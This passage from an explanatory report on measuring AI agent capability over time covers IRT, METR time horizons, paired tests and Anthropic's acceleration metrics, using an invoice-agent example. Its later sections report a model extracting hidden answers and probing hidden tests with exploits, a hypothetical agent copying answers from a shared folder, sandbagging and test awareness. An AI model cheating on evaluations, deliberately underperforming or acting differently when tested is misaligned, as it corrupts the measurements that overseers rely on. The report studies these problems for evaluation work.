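where *μ* is the overall mean, *α*ₘ is the effect of the model, *β*ₕ is the effect of the scaffold, *γ*ₘₕ is what the particular pairing adds or removes, and *ε* is the variation between reruns. Estimating all four requires running each model in each scaffold more than once. For one old and one new version of each, that means at least eight runs of the test. If April's vendor changed the scaffold along with the model, the invoice company would need those runs to attribute the change, but only the old and new agents to measure its total size.

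The vendor's own comparison of the two models may not be conclusive either, because a model that is better in the vendor's scaffold could be worse in the customer's. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank in different scaffolds, using a coefficient that approaches 1 as the rankings become more alike. The coefficient ranged from 0.15 on a web browsing test to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide margins of error.

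Some of the gains that seem to come from a better scaffold come from more computation at run time. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that prompts an agent to stop and report difficulties. With this scaffold, the agent used more tokens than the plain version in every comparison, at the same reasoning setting. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles, average scores and average costs rose in the same order across four scaffolds. The extra spending may not have caused the gains, since an agent that reaches more levels also has more left to do. But the record should include the number of tokens an agent actually used, because token use can change while the reasoning setting stays the same.

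### Agents that rewrite themselves

A self-evolving agent turns its experience into notes, procedures or code and uses them in later tasks. The invoice agent does this on a small scale. *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent can accumulate this material, change its behaviour and raise its score without a lasting gain in ability. Developers usually take these three signs as evidence that the method works.

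Ban and colleagues used Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins, because a program can check whether a move is good. Three agents with the same underlying model learned by playing. The researchers then froze the agents and used up to 1,876 fixed positions to test what each had learned. They also had the second and third agents play full games against their strongest opponent program.

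The third agent, based on a method called DGM, rewrote its own strategy code. Between two successive versions its evolutionary score, which it used to decide which versions to keep, rose from 347.0 to 357.8. Its wins against the strongest opponent fell from 19 to 9 in 20 games, and the other 11 games ended undecided. The formula for the score explains how both could happen:

*S* = 50*W*₁ + 100*W*₂ + 150*W*₃ + 20*B* + *L* + 2*F*

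*W*₁ to *W*₃ are the win rates against three opponents of increasing strength, *B* is the agent's best rate of blocking an opponent's winning move, *L* is the average length of games against the strongest opponent, and *F* counts strong attacking formations. Winning 9 games in 20 instead of 19 lowers the score by 75 points, but games that last 75 moves longer raise it by the same amount. The score came from a separate, smaller set of games, so the figures do not match exactly. The next two versions won none of their 20 games.

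An agent based on Reflexion, which writes itself short lessons in text, improved for a different reason. Ban and colleagues split its success rate into two factors:

P(good move) = P(legal move) × P(good move | legal move)

Without lessons this was 49.8% × 16.0% ≈ 8.0%, and with one set of lessons it was 83.5% × 12.3% ≈ 10.3%. The first factor rose because the agent broke the rules less often, and the second fell because it chose slightly worse among the legal moves. An invoice agent could improve similarly by learning to write amounts in the right format, without getting any better at deciding whom to pay. The company should still record such a gain, because mistaken payment orders that used to fail for their format would now go through.

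The Voyager agent writes small programs and a script that chooses between them. It reached a winning position in all 20 games but won none. Its script checked whether to block the opponent before checking whether it could win. When Ban and colleagues deleted one of the attacking programs, the agent won all 20 games. Deleting part of an agent's memory can therefore sharply increase its ability, so the company should log any clean-up of the invoice agent's notes as a change.

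These results come from one game and one underlying model, and the fixed positions are an imperfect measure. DGM's original strategy made acceptable moves in 48.7% of the main set of positions and won all 20 games, while its first descendant made acceptable moves in 78.6% and lost all 20. A company that tested only isolated steps of invoice work could likewise mistake a worse agent for a better one, so the baseline also needs some complete tasks.

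### Accepting changes against a fixed reference

To decide whether an agent may keep a change it has made to itself, Lonkar proposes freezing the changed agent and testing it on tasks that played no part in producing the change. The company chooses two kinds of metric in advance. At least one *primary* metric must improve by a stated amount over the version now in use. Every *protected* metric must stay within a stated tolerance of a fixed earlier version, the reference. However well it scores, the change must also pass checks on matters such as permissions, and then a limited trial in real use.

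The company keeps the fixed reference to catch slow decline. If it tolerates a loss of two points and compares each version only with the one before, the agent could lose 20 points over ten updates without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with January's instead limits the total loss to two points.

Lonkar's protected metrics guard against losses, but re-evaluation also has to catch gains. For abilities that would matter in a fraud, such as producing a convincing purchase order, the company can reverse the test and require a new evaluation when a score rises more than a stated amount above January's level. Comparing with January is just as important here, because a gain of one point a week would never look large in weekly comparisons.

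Proving that a change meets these conditions takes a lot of data. Lonkar subtracts a margin for chance from the average observed improvement. For *n* tasks and an accepted error rate *e*, with scores between 0 and 1, the margin is

√(2 ln(1/*e*) / *n*)

With the invoice agent's 200 tasks and an error rate of 5%, the margin is 0.17, so an average improvement of less than 17 points would not be enough to show that the agent had improved. The formula allows for the largest possible variation in scores, and methods that use the actual variation can need fewer tasks. Lonkar adds a second margin for errors by the scorer, estimated by comparing the scorer with a more trusted method on separate tasks. In one worked example, the first update tested needs 84,564 observations for each metric.

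Lonkar tested the procedure only in simulation. When the scorer exaggerated improvements by 0.25, the procedure without its second margin accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while the full procedure accepted none. But when the check on the scorer used unrepresentative tasks, the full procedure accepted harmful updates in all 3,000. The guarantee therefore depends on checking the scorer with representative tasks, and a company with 200 tasks can't obtain it anyway. The company can still freeze each version of its agent, test it on fresh tasks and keep comparing it with the January baseline.

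The reference will eventually need replacing, for instance once the company has fully evaluated the agent after July. Lonkar requires a *bridge test*, which runs the old and new references on the same measures and allows the replacement only if any loss is within a tolerance *ρ*. After *K* replacements, an agent within *ε* of the latest reference has lost at most

*ε* + *ρ*₁ + … + *ρ*_K

compared with the original. With a tolerance of two points for the agent and one for each of two replacements, the total is four. The company can run a bridge test only while January's agent still works, so it has to do so before the vendor withdraws the old model.

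## Scoring change on a common scale of tests

The percentage of tasks an agent passes depends on the test as well as the agent. If the invoice company replaces some of January's tasks with easier ones, the score rises even though the agent hasn't changed. The same change in ability also moves the score less when the score is near 0% or 100%. To compare January's agent with April's, or with a later one that takes a harder test, the company has to separate the agent's ability from the difficulty of the tasks.

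### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory (IRT), a family of methods from educational and psychological testing, puts ability and difficulty on one scale. In a common version, the probability that an agent completes a task is

*P* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is now the agent's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, *a* is the slope and σ is the logistic function again. An agent succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The slope sets how sharply success rises around that point. A task with ambiguous instructions tends to have a low slope, since strong agents fail it nearly as often as weak ones.

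The same formula, rearranged, is

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a*(*θ* − *b*)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which has no upper or lower limit. With a slope of 1, one extra unit of ability always adds 1 to the log-odds. That same unit raises an agent's success rate from 5% to 12.5% on a hard task, from 50% to 73% on a moderate one and from 98% to 99.3% on a very easy one.

Evaluators estimate abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. They need results from several agents of different strengths. If only January's and April's agents have tried a task and both passed it, the task could be trivial or barely within their ability. The invoice company could find out which by running a few weaker and stronger rented models on its 200 tasks.

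### Linking one version to another

Scores from two versions of an agent can be compared even if the versions took different tests, as long as other results link the tests. Suppose January's agent passes 48% of the original tasks and April's passes 58%. If we assume for simplicity that each set of tasks has a single difficulty and a slope of 1, January's agent is 0.08 log-odds below the original set's difficulty and April's is 0.32 above it.

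The company then writes a harder set and gives it to April's agent, which passes 30%, putting it 0.85 below the new set's difficulty. The same agent was 0.32 above the old set's difficulty, so the new set is 0.32 + 0.85 = 1.17 units harder. In October the company uses only the new set, and the agent passes 40%, which puts it 0.41 below that set's difficulty. October's agent is therefore 1.17 - 0.41 = 0.76 above the old set's difficulty and should pass about 68% of the original tasks.

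Linking makes the comparison of January with October less precise because it uses four scores instead of two. With 200 tasks in each set, the margin of error is about 40% wider than if both agents had taken the original test. The calculation also assumes that the same April agent took both sets. If that agent had improved by accumulating notes over the summer, the new tasks would look easier than they are. The company therefore has to freeze a copy of April's agent, including its memory.

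The zero point and unit of such a scale are conventions. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted success rates unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. An ability of 2.6 means nothing until someone fixes the zero point and unit, and even then "twice as able" has no meaning. A company that refits its scale each quarter has to fix them the same way each time. Otherwise January's score will shift, and the shift could be mistaken for a change in the agent.

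### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. They modelled the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b))

where *C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty and *α*_b is its slope. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs. The overlaps supply the links, so they left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

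On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses the same approach with a different zero and unit, so its figures look different. Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting differences in terms of familiar models. For instance, OpenAI's o1-mini scores above GPT-4 by about half the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

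A single capability score per model fits most benchmark results fairly well, but it hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. The choice of benchmarks also affects how much weight each kind of task gets. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence without adding any information, because the method uses average scores rather than results on individual questions.

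The index could give the invoice company a free first indication of April's change. If the vendor names the old and new models and the index covers both, the company can see which is more capable in general and by roughly how much. The index wouldn't show how the new model works in the company's own scaffold, and it wouldn't reflect July's permission or October's notes.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed *xbench* to track agents as commercial products. They collected 50 tasks from headhunters and 50 requests from advertisers looking for influencers, with a pool of 836 to choose from. They plan to keep adding tasks from live business and to let agents work with changing websites and tools. A product's score could then fall because the tasks had become harder or the websites had changed, so they propose an index that stays consistent over time. Any such index needs something unchanged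 to link one period with the next. Agent products often change, since vendors update them and withdraw the old versions. The invoice company can at least keep copies of its tasks and all their files.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Ability scores on an IRT scale have no everyday meaning, so METR expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length, measured this way, at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

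Time Horizon 1.1, the task set that METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR times skilled contractors as they attempt tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable human result, it uses estimates. It had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

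METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next steps. Evaluators choose a scaffold for the new model and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, look for runs in which it exploited a bug, and correct the scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

METR then fits a curve to the results. It models the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as

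*p* = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

This is the IRT formula with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. METR finds the *h* and *β* that make the agent's results most likely. It gives each task a weight of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in the same family, so that 20 variations on one problem count as about 4.5 tasks. The value of *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is

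*h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For an 80% success rate and a *β* of 0.87, this is about a fifth of *h*.

To get an interval, METR repeatedly resamples the families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, and fits the curve again each time. The interval therefore covers uncertainty about which tasks happen to be in the set as well as luck within a run. In minutes, the January values and their 95% intervals were:

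| Model | Earlier set of 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the second set of tasks than on the first, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mostly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. A company that compared an old agent's horizon on the first set with a new agent's horizon on the second could measure a large gain even if the new agent were no more capable.

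A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on any one two-hour task may be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than the staff who know it.

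### The March correction and other sources of error

In March 2026 METR found that its fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat (METR, 2026). A strong agent passes most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through those high success rates falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

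Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists corrected values from the data file METR was publishing in October 2026. The slope in the last column is the fall in log-odds of success each time task length doubles, and it follows from the ratio of the two horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 0.54 |
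| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 0.41 |

At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.6 has about twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, but at 80% their horizons are almost equal. A company that lets an agent work unsupervised should probably care more about the 80% figure.

The value for Opus 4.6 is also sensitive to changes in the task results and the task set. When METR replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better scores lowered the horizon because the curve no longer had to stay flat to accommodate a few failures on easy tasks. Excluding the public tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspected that this showed how much a handful of tasks can affect the result, and Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the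 public tasks.

Errors in the human times add to this. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Allowing for such noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR was very unsure of the figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026) instead accounted for people's failed attempts, and this raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that reanalysis. An error that inflates all the horizons alike matters little when comparing two agents, but a great deal when a rule uses a fixed number of hours.

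### The invoice agent in April

Suppose that January's agent passed 96 of its 200 tasks, not the 150 assumed earlier, and that April's agent passes 116 of the same tasks. The success rate rises from 48% to 58%. The simplest test treats the two results as independent samples. With *p* as the overall success rate of 53%, it gives

*z* = (0.58 − 0.48) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / 200) ≈ 2.0

If the two agents were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 22 comparisons.

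This test ignores the fact that both agents took the same tasks. A paired comparison uses it:

| | April passes | April fails |
|---|---|---|
| January passed | 84 | 12 |
| January failed | 32 | 72 |

The 156 tasks with the same result both times provide no evidence about which agent is better. On the other 44, two equally good agents should produce about as many gains as losses, so

*z* = (32 − 12) / √(32 + 12) ≈ 3.0

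which would occur by chance about once in 400 comparisons. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. It already allows for the chance flips that occur when an unchanged agent repeats a test. The paired comparison costs the company nothing except keeping the result of each task, and it should be the default.

METR found something similar when it moved its tests from one software platform to another. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on the old platform and 6.0 on the new one, and the intervals overlapped heavily. But a paired test across tasks showed that both GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old platform. Most of the width of a horizon's interval comes from the choice of tasks, and that part largely cancels when both versions take the same tasks. Overlapping intervals are therefore poor evidence that an agent has not changed.

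Pairing doesn't correct for tasks that are near copies of each other. If the invoice tasks came in groups of four whose results always changed together, the company would have only 8 independent gains and 3 independent losses, and *z* would fall to 1.5. It should count each group as one task or, like METR, give the tasks in it less weight.

The next question is how large the gain is. In log-odds it is

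ln(116/84) − ln(96/104) ≈ 0.40

Suppose the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time a task doubles in length. A gain of 0.40 then offsets 0.40 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67 doublings, so April's time horizon is 2^0.67 ≈ 1.6 times as long as January's. The paired data give a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 2.1 for this ratio. Treating the samples as independent would widen it to between 1.0 and 2.5.

The ratio depends heavily on the slope. At 0.41, the slope of Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, the same results would mean a horizon about twice as long. The company can estimate its own slope by timing clerks on a sample of the tasks. The calculation also assumes that all 200 tasks are of similar length. If they range from seconds to hours, the log-odds of the overall success rate will understate the gain, and the company should fit METR's curve to the results of the individual tasks.

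Human time may be a weak guide to difficulty for short office tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used an IRT model to estimate how hard each task was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

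Nguyen and Fithian studied software tasks, so the flat stretch may not exist in invoice work, but much of that work takes a clerk between 2 and 30 minutes. The company would do better to record the change in log-odds as its main result and treat the horizon ratio as a rough translation of it.

### When the agent cheats

All of this assumes that a pass means the agent did the task. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

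Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because it left METR without data on several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

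The same problem can change the conclusion about the invoice agent. Suppose reviewers find that 10 of the 32 tasks April's agent newly passed were solved by copying the correct payment list from a file the evaluators had left in a shared folder. Counting those 10 as failures leaves 22 gains against 12 losses, so *z* falls from 3.0 to 1.7. The rise in log-odds halves to 0.20, and the horizon ratio falls to about 1.3. The company could no longer be confident that the agent had improved at invoices.

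Marking the 10 as failures is right for measuring skill at invoice work. These 10 results are still important, because an agent that looks through shared folders for answers may find other things there too. The company should report them separately and give the result under both scoring rules. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so both versions need the same instructions.

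### Tests that run out

Evaluators can use IRT to calculate how much less they learn from a test as an agent nears a perfect score. The information a task provides about ability is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is largest when the agent passes half the time. About 13 tasks with a 98% success rate provide as much information as one with a 50% rate. The invoice company's 200 tasks are well chosen in this respect, since January's agent passed about half of them.

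METR's tasks have become too easy for the strongest models. The newsletter Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quoted METR's David Rein, who said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the existing tasks.

Adding harder tasks, the usual remedy, works for a while. In January METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval dropped from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But in its February progress report, METR (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated. The additions also changed what the test measured, as GPT-5's 55% rise shows. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on its earlier list, partly because some were no longer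 available. A company should write harder tasks before it needs them and run the current agent on both the old and new sets while that agent is still available.

METR released a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

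### Tests that differ from the work

These results support an older complaint that tests favour tasks a program can score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where the work is messier and agents manage much shorter tasks. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

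METR largely accepts the point about tasks. It says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents did substantially worse when evaluators judged their output as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It argues that horizons in other fields have shown similar exponential growth, even though their absolute levels differ. That argument is reasonable for long-term trends, but Naam's data are evidence against relying on it over a few months. It doesn't help with a particular agent, because the agent's new model may have improved only at things a program can check.

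A company does better to draw its tasks from real work, but its tests will still miss some of that work. Chen and colleagues, working with headhunters on xbench, left out interviews and cold calls because they had no good way to test them. The invoice company can easily test whether a total is right, but will find it hard to test whether the agent handles an angry supplier well. It also has to keep its tests of abilities that matter in a fraud, since tasks drawn from daily work won't cover them.

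### Agents that underperform or recognise a test

An agent may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's *Featured Research* lists MALT, a dataset of natural and prompted examples of sandbagging and other behaviours that threaten the integrity of evaluations. Researchers can use such examples to check whether their detection methods work.

Item response theory (IRT) offers a partial check for deliberate underperformance. An agent that passes hard tasks and fails easy ones doesn't fit the IRT curve, and evaluators can read through those failures. The signal is weak because honest models also occasionally fail very easy tasks, as METR found. An agent could also fail everything above a chosen difficulty, and its results would look exactly like those of a less able agent, so no analysis of scores alone can rule that out.

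If both versions of the agent hold back to the same degree on the tests, the comparison between them may still be roughly right, but if only the new version does, its scores can hide a real gain. The agent's daily work is a useful check on the test score, because one genuine success is enough to show an ability. If April's agent splits a complicated bill correctly for a real supplier but fails every such task in the test, the test score is too low.

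An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, for instance by being more careful than usual. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR could observe this because OpenAI gave it access to the model's unedited reasoning. It was reassured that OpenAI avoids training against that reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. But METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

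A company that rents its model may not be able to see the model's unedited reasoning. But it can build test cases from real invoices, disconnect the payment step for them, and put them in the same queue as ordinary work. It can then compare the agent's error rates on test cases and real cases of similar difficulty. A persistent gap would be a reason to distrust the test, but equal error rates would not prove that the agent hadn't noticed it was being tested.

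### Jumps that come from the metric

Sometimes a score jumps between two versions because of the scoring rule. Around 2022, many researchers believed that language models acquired some abilities suddenly as they grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric produced many of these jumps. Researchers had often given credit only for a completely correct answer, which makes smooth progress look sudden.

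Suppose the invoice agent has to copy a 20-character bank account number and gets each character right independently with probability *q*. The chance of a perfect copy is *q*^20, which rises from 12% to 36% and then 82% as *q* rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and then 0.99. A test that counted correct characters would show a steady improvement of nine percentage points. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that the jumps in arithmetic tasks largely disappeared when they switched to metrics that give partial credit.

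Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that popularised the idea of emergent abilities, replied that for many tasks people want a completely correct answer. For example, a payment order with 19 correct characters out of 20 will not pay the supplier. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps remain even under metrics that give partial credit. On those tasks, models did no better than guessing until their training reached a certain point.

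Even after scores are converted to log-odds, they can exaggerate a gain in ability. The log-odds of a perfect copy still rise from about −2.0 to 1.5 as *q* goes from 0.90 to 0.99. Time horizons can exaggerate gains too. If difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian found, a small gain in ability can extend an agent's horizon across most of that range, multiplying it several times.

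Both kinds of score are useful to the invoice company. The share of perfect payment orders tracks the harm more closely, because only a valid order moves money. The share of correct characters starts to rise earlier, while nearly every order still fails. If it rises from 90% to 95% in one release, the company has some warning that the next release could produce mostly valid orders.

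## Measuring whether progress has sped up

The comparisons so far measure the amount of change between two dates. A *rate* is that amount divided by the time it took. The invoice agent gained 0.40 log-odds between January and April. If the same gain had taken a year, the rate would have been a quarter as high.

A rate can serve as an alarm because every evaluation schedule assumes one. If a developer accepts at most *D* points of unmeasured change, and its models gain *r* points a year, the longest acceptable interval between evaluations is

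*T* = *D* / *r*

With *D* = 6 and *r* = 12, the developer has to evaluate every six months. If progress doubles to 24 points a year, the developer should evaluate every three months, because 12 points of change would accumulate over a six-month interval. The alarm means only that the interval may have become too long, not that any agent has become dangerous.

A company with one agent has too few versions to estimate a rate of progress, but a developer with a long series of models can try. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed attempt.

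### The slope ratio

Anthropic introduced its method in the April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to partner organisations for defensive security work. It refitted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with its own data and called the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The fit uses item response theory to put about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, while most of the benchmarks are internal. Few models have results on both public and internal benchmarks, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

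Anthropic then takes the best configuration of each Claude model, drops any model that didn't beat the earlier ones, and plots the rest against time. It picks one model as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The *slope ratio* is

*R* = *s*_late / *s*_early

where *s*_late and *s*_early are the two slopes in points per year. A ratio of 1 means no acceleration. Changing the zero or the unit of the index leaves the ratio the same.

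Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and found that progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after the break as before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The line fitted from Opus 4.6 onward covers only two months and includes one model beyond the breakpoint, so the 4.3 ratio is weak evidence of a lasting rate.

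To check the result, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models and fitted the index again. It also repeated the whole fit at each past release date, using only the data available then. This second check can show whether new models always look like a break in the trend on the day they come out. Anthropic first describes the ratio as relatively stable under these tests, but later concludes that the degree of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and method. The upward direction of the bend seems better supported than any particular size.

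Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score is imprecise, and another reasonable selection could make it look stronger or weaker. The published error bars may also be too narrow. Anthropic computed them by refitting 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. If the score were a simple average, it would vary only about half as much across these subsamples as across new sets of benchmarks.

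A change in the mix can make an overall trend accelerate even when none of its parts has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share did. A capability index could accelerate in the same way if its maintainers kept replacing saturated tests with coding tests, and coding was improving faster than everything else.

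### What one new model can show

Suppose a developer's models have gained 12 points a year, and its newest model gained 8 points in four months. That is 24 points a year, so the slope ratio is 2. If the 8-point gain could be off by 3 points either way, the true gain is between 5 and 11 points. That is 15 to 33 points a year, so the ratio is between 1.25 and 2.75. The developer can conclude that progress has sped up, but not that its rate has doubled.

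The release date affects the ratio as much as the score does. If the developer had held the same model back for two months, the gain would have been 8 points in six months and the ratio 1.33. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and published the model's system card six weeks later, on 7 April.

The baseline is uncertain too. If the earlier slope were 15 points a year instead of 12, the original ratio would fall from 2 to 1.6.

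One point also can't separate a step from a bend. In a step, a single advance lifts one model and progress then returns to its old rate. In a bend, the new rate lasts. If the old rate is 12 points a year and the new one 24, the two cases develop like this:

| Months since the breakpoint | Step: points gained | Step: ratio | Bend: points gained | Bend: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2.0 | 8 | 2.0 |
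| 8 | 12 | 1.5 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 20 | 1.25 | 32 | 2.0 |

With an error of 3 points either way, the two ranges overlap until more than ten months after the breakpoint. A developer that waits until they no longer overlap may therefore follow an outdated schedule for most of a year. Shortening the interval between evaluations at once, and lengthening it again if the ratio falls, does less harm than waiting.

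### The doubled-rate threshold

The slope ratio informs a capability threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July, covers AI that automates or greatly accelerates research. Anthropic fears a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development and other dangerous capabilities arrive very quickly as a result.

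Models meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also meet it if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall capabilities, plausibly due in large part to automated research. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three model generations. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

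Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. Two baseline years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate is an 81-fold scale-up in one year. An 18-fold scale-up, twice the baseline 9, is only ln 18 / ln 9 ≈ 1.3 times the baseline rate. A slope ratio of 2 matches this definition only if the index rises linearly with the logarithm of the scale-up.

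The ratio also doesn't show why the pace changed. Anthropic could have sped up by hiring people or buying chips, so in the Mythos Preview card it uses the overall pace only to rule out acceleration caused by AI, reasoning that AI can't be driving a rise if the pace hasn't risen. This can rule out a doubling that has already happened, but not one that Anthropic expects. A steady pace also doesn't show that AI contributes little, because AI might be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, for example if human researchers were running out of easy improvements.

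### What caused the bend in April

Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that the model didn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. It gave four other reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling.

The most direct argument is that people made the advances. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved, who confirmed they had worked without significant help from the models of the time. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic keeps the details secret as sensitive research, though it says it gave external reviewers more detail. The claim is plausible, because the models available during that work were weaker. But it covers only "the gains we can identify", and it relies on staff remembering accurately how much the models helped them. It also doesn't carry over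 to later models, each of which needs its own investigation.

Anthropic next argues that a bend ending at Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building that model, so any AI responsible for the bend would be an earlier model. This is correct, but it makes the slope less useful as a warning. The slope can't show whether the newest model is speeding up progress, because that model's contribution appears only after its successors exist.

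Anthropic also surveyed technical staff, who put their productivity with Mythos Preview at about four times what it would be without AI. It argued that this doesn't translate into four times the progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. The simplest model behind such an estimate is

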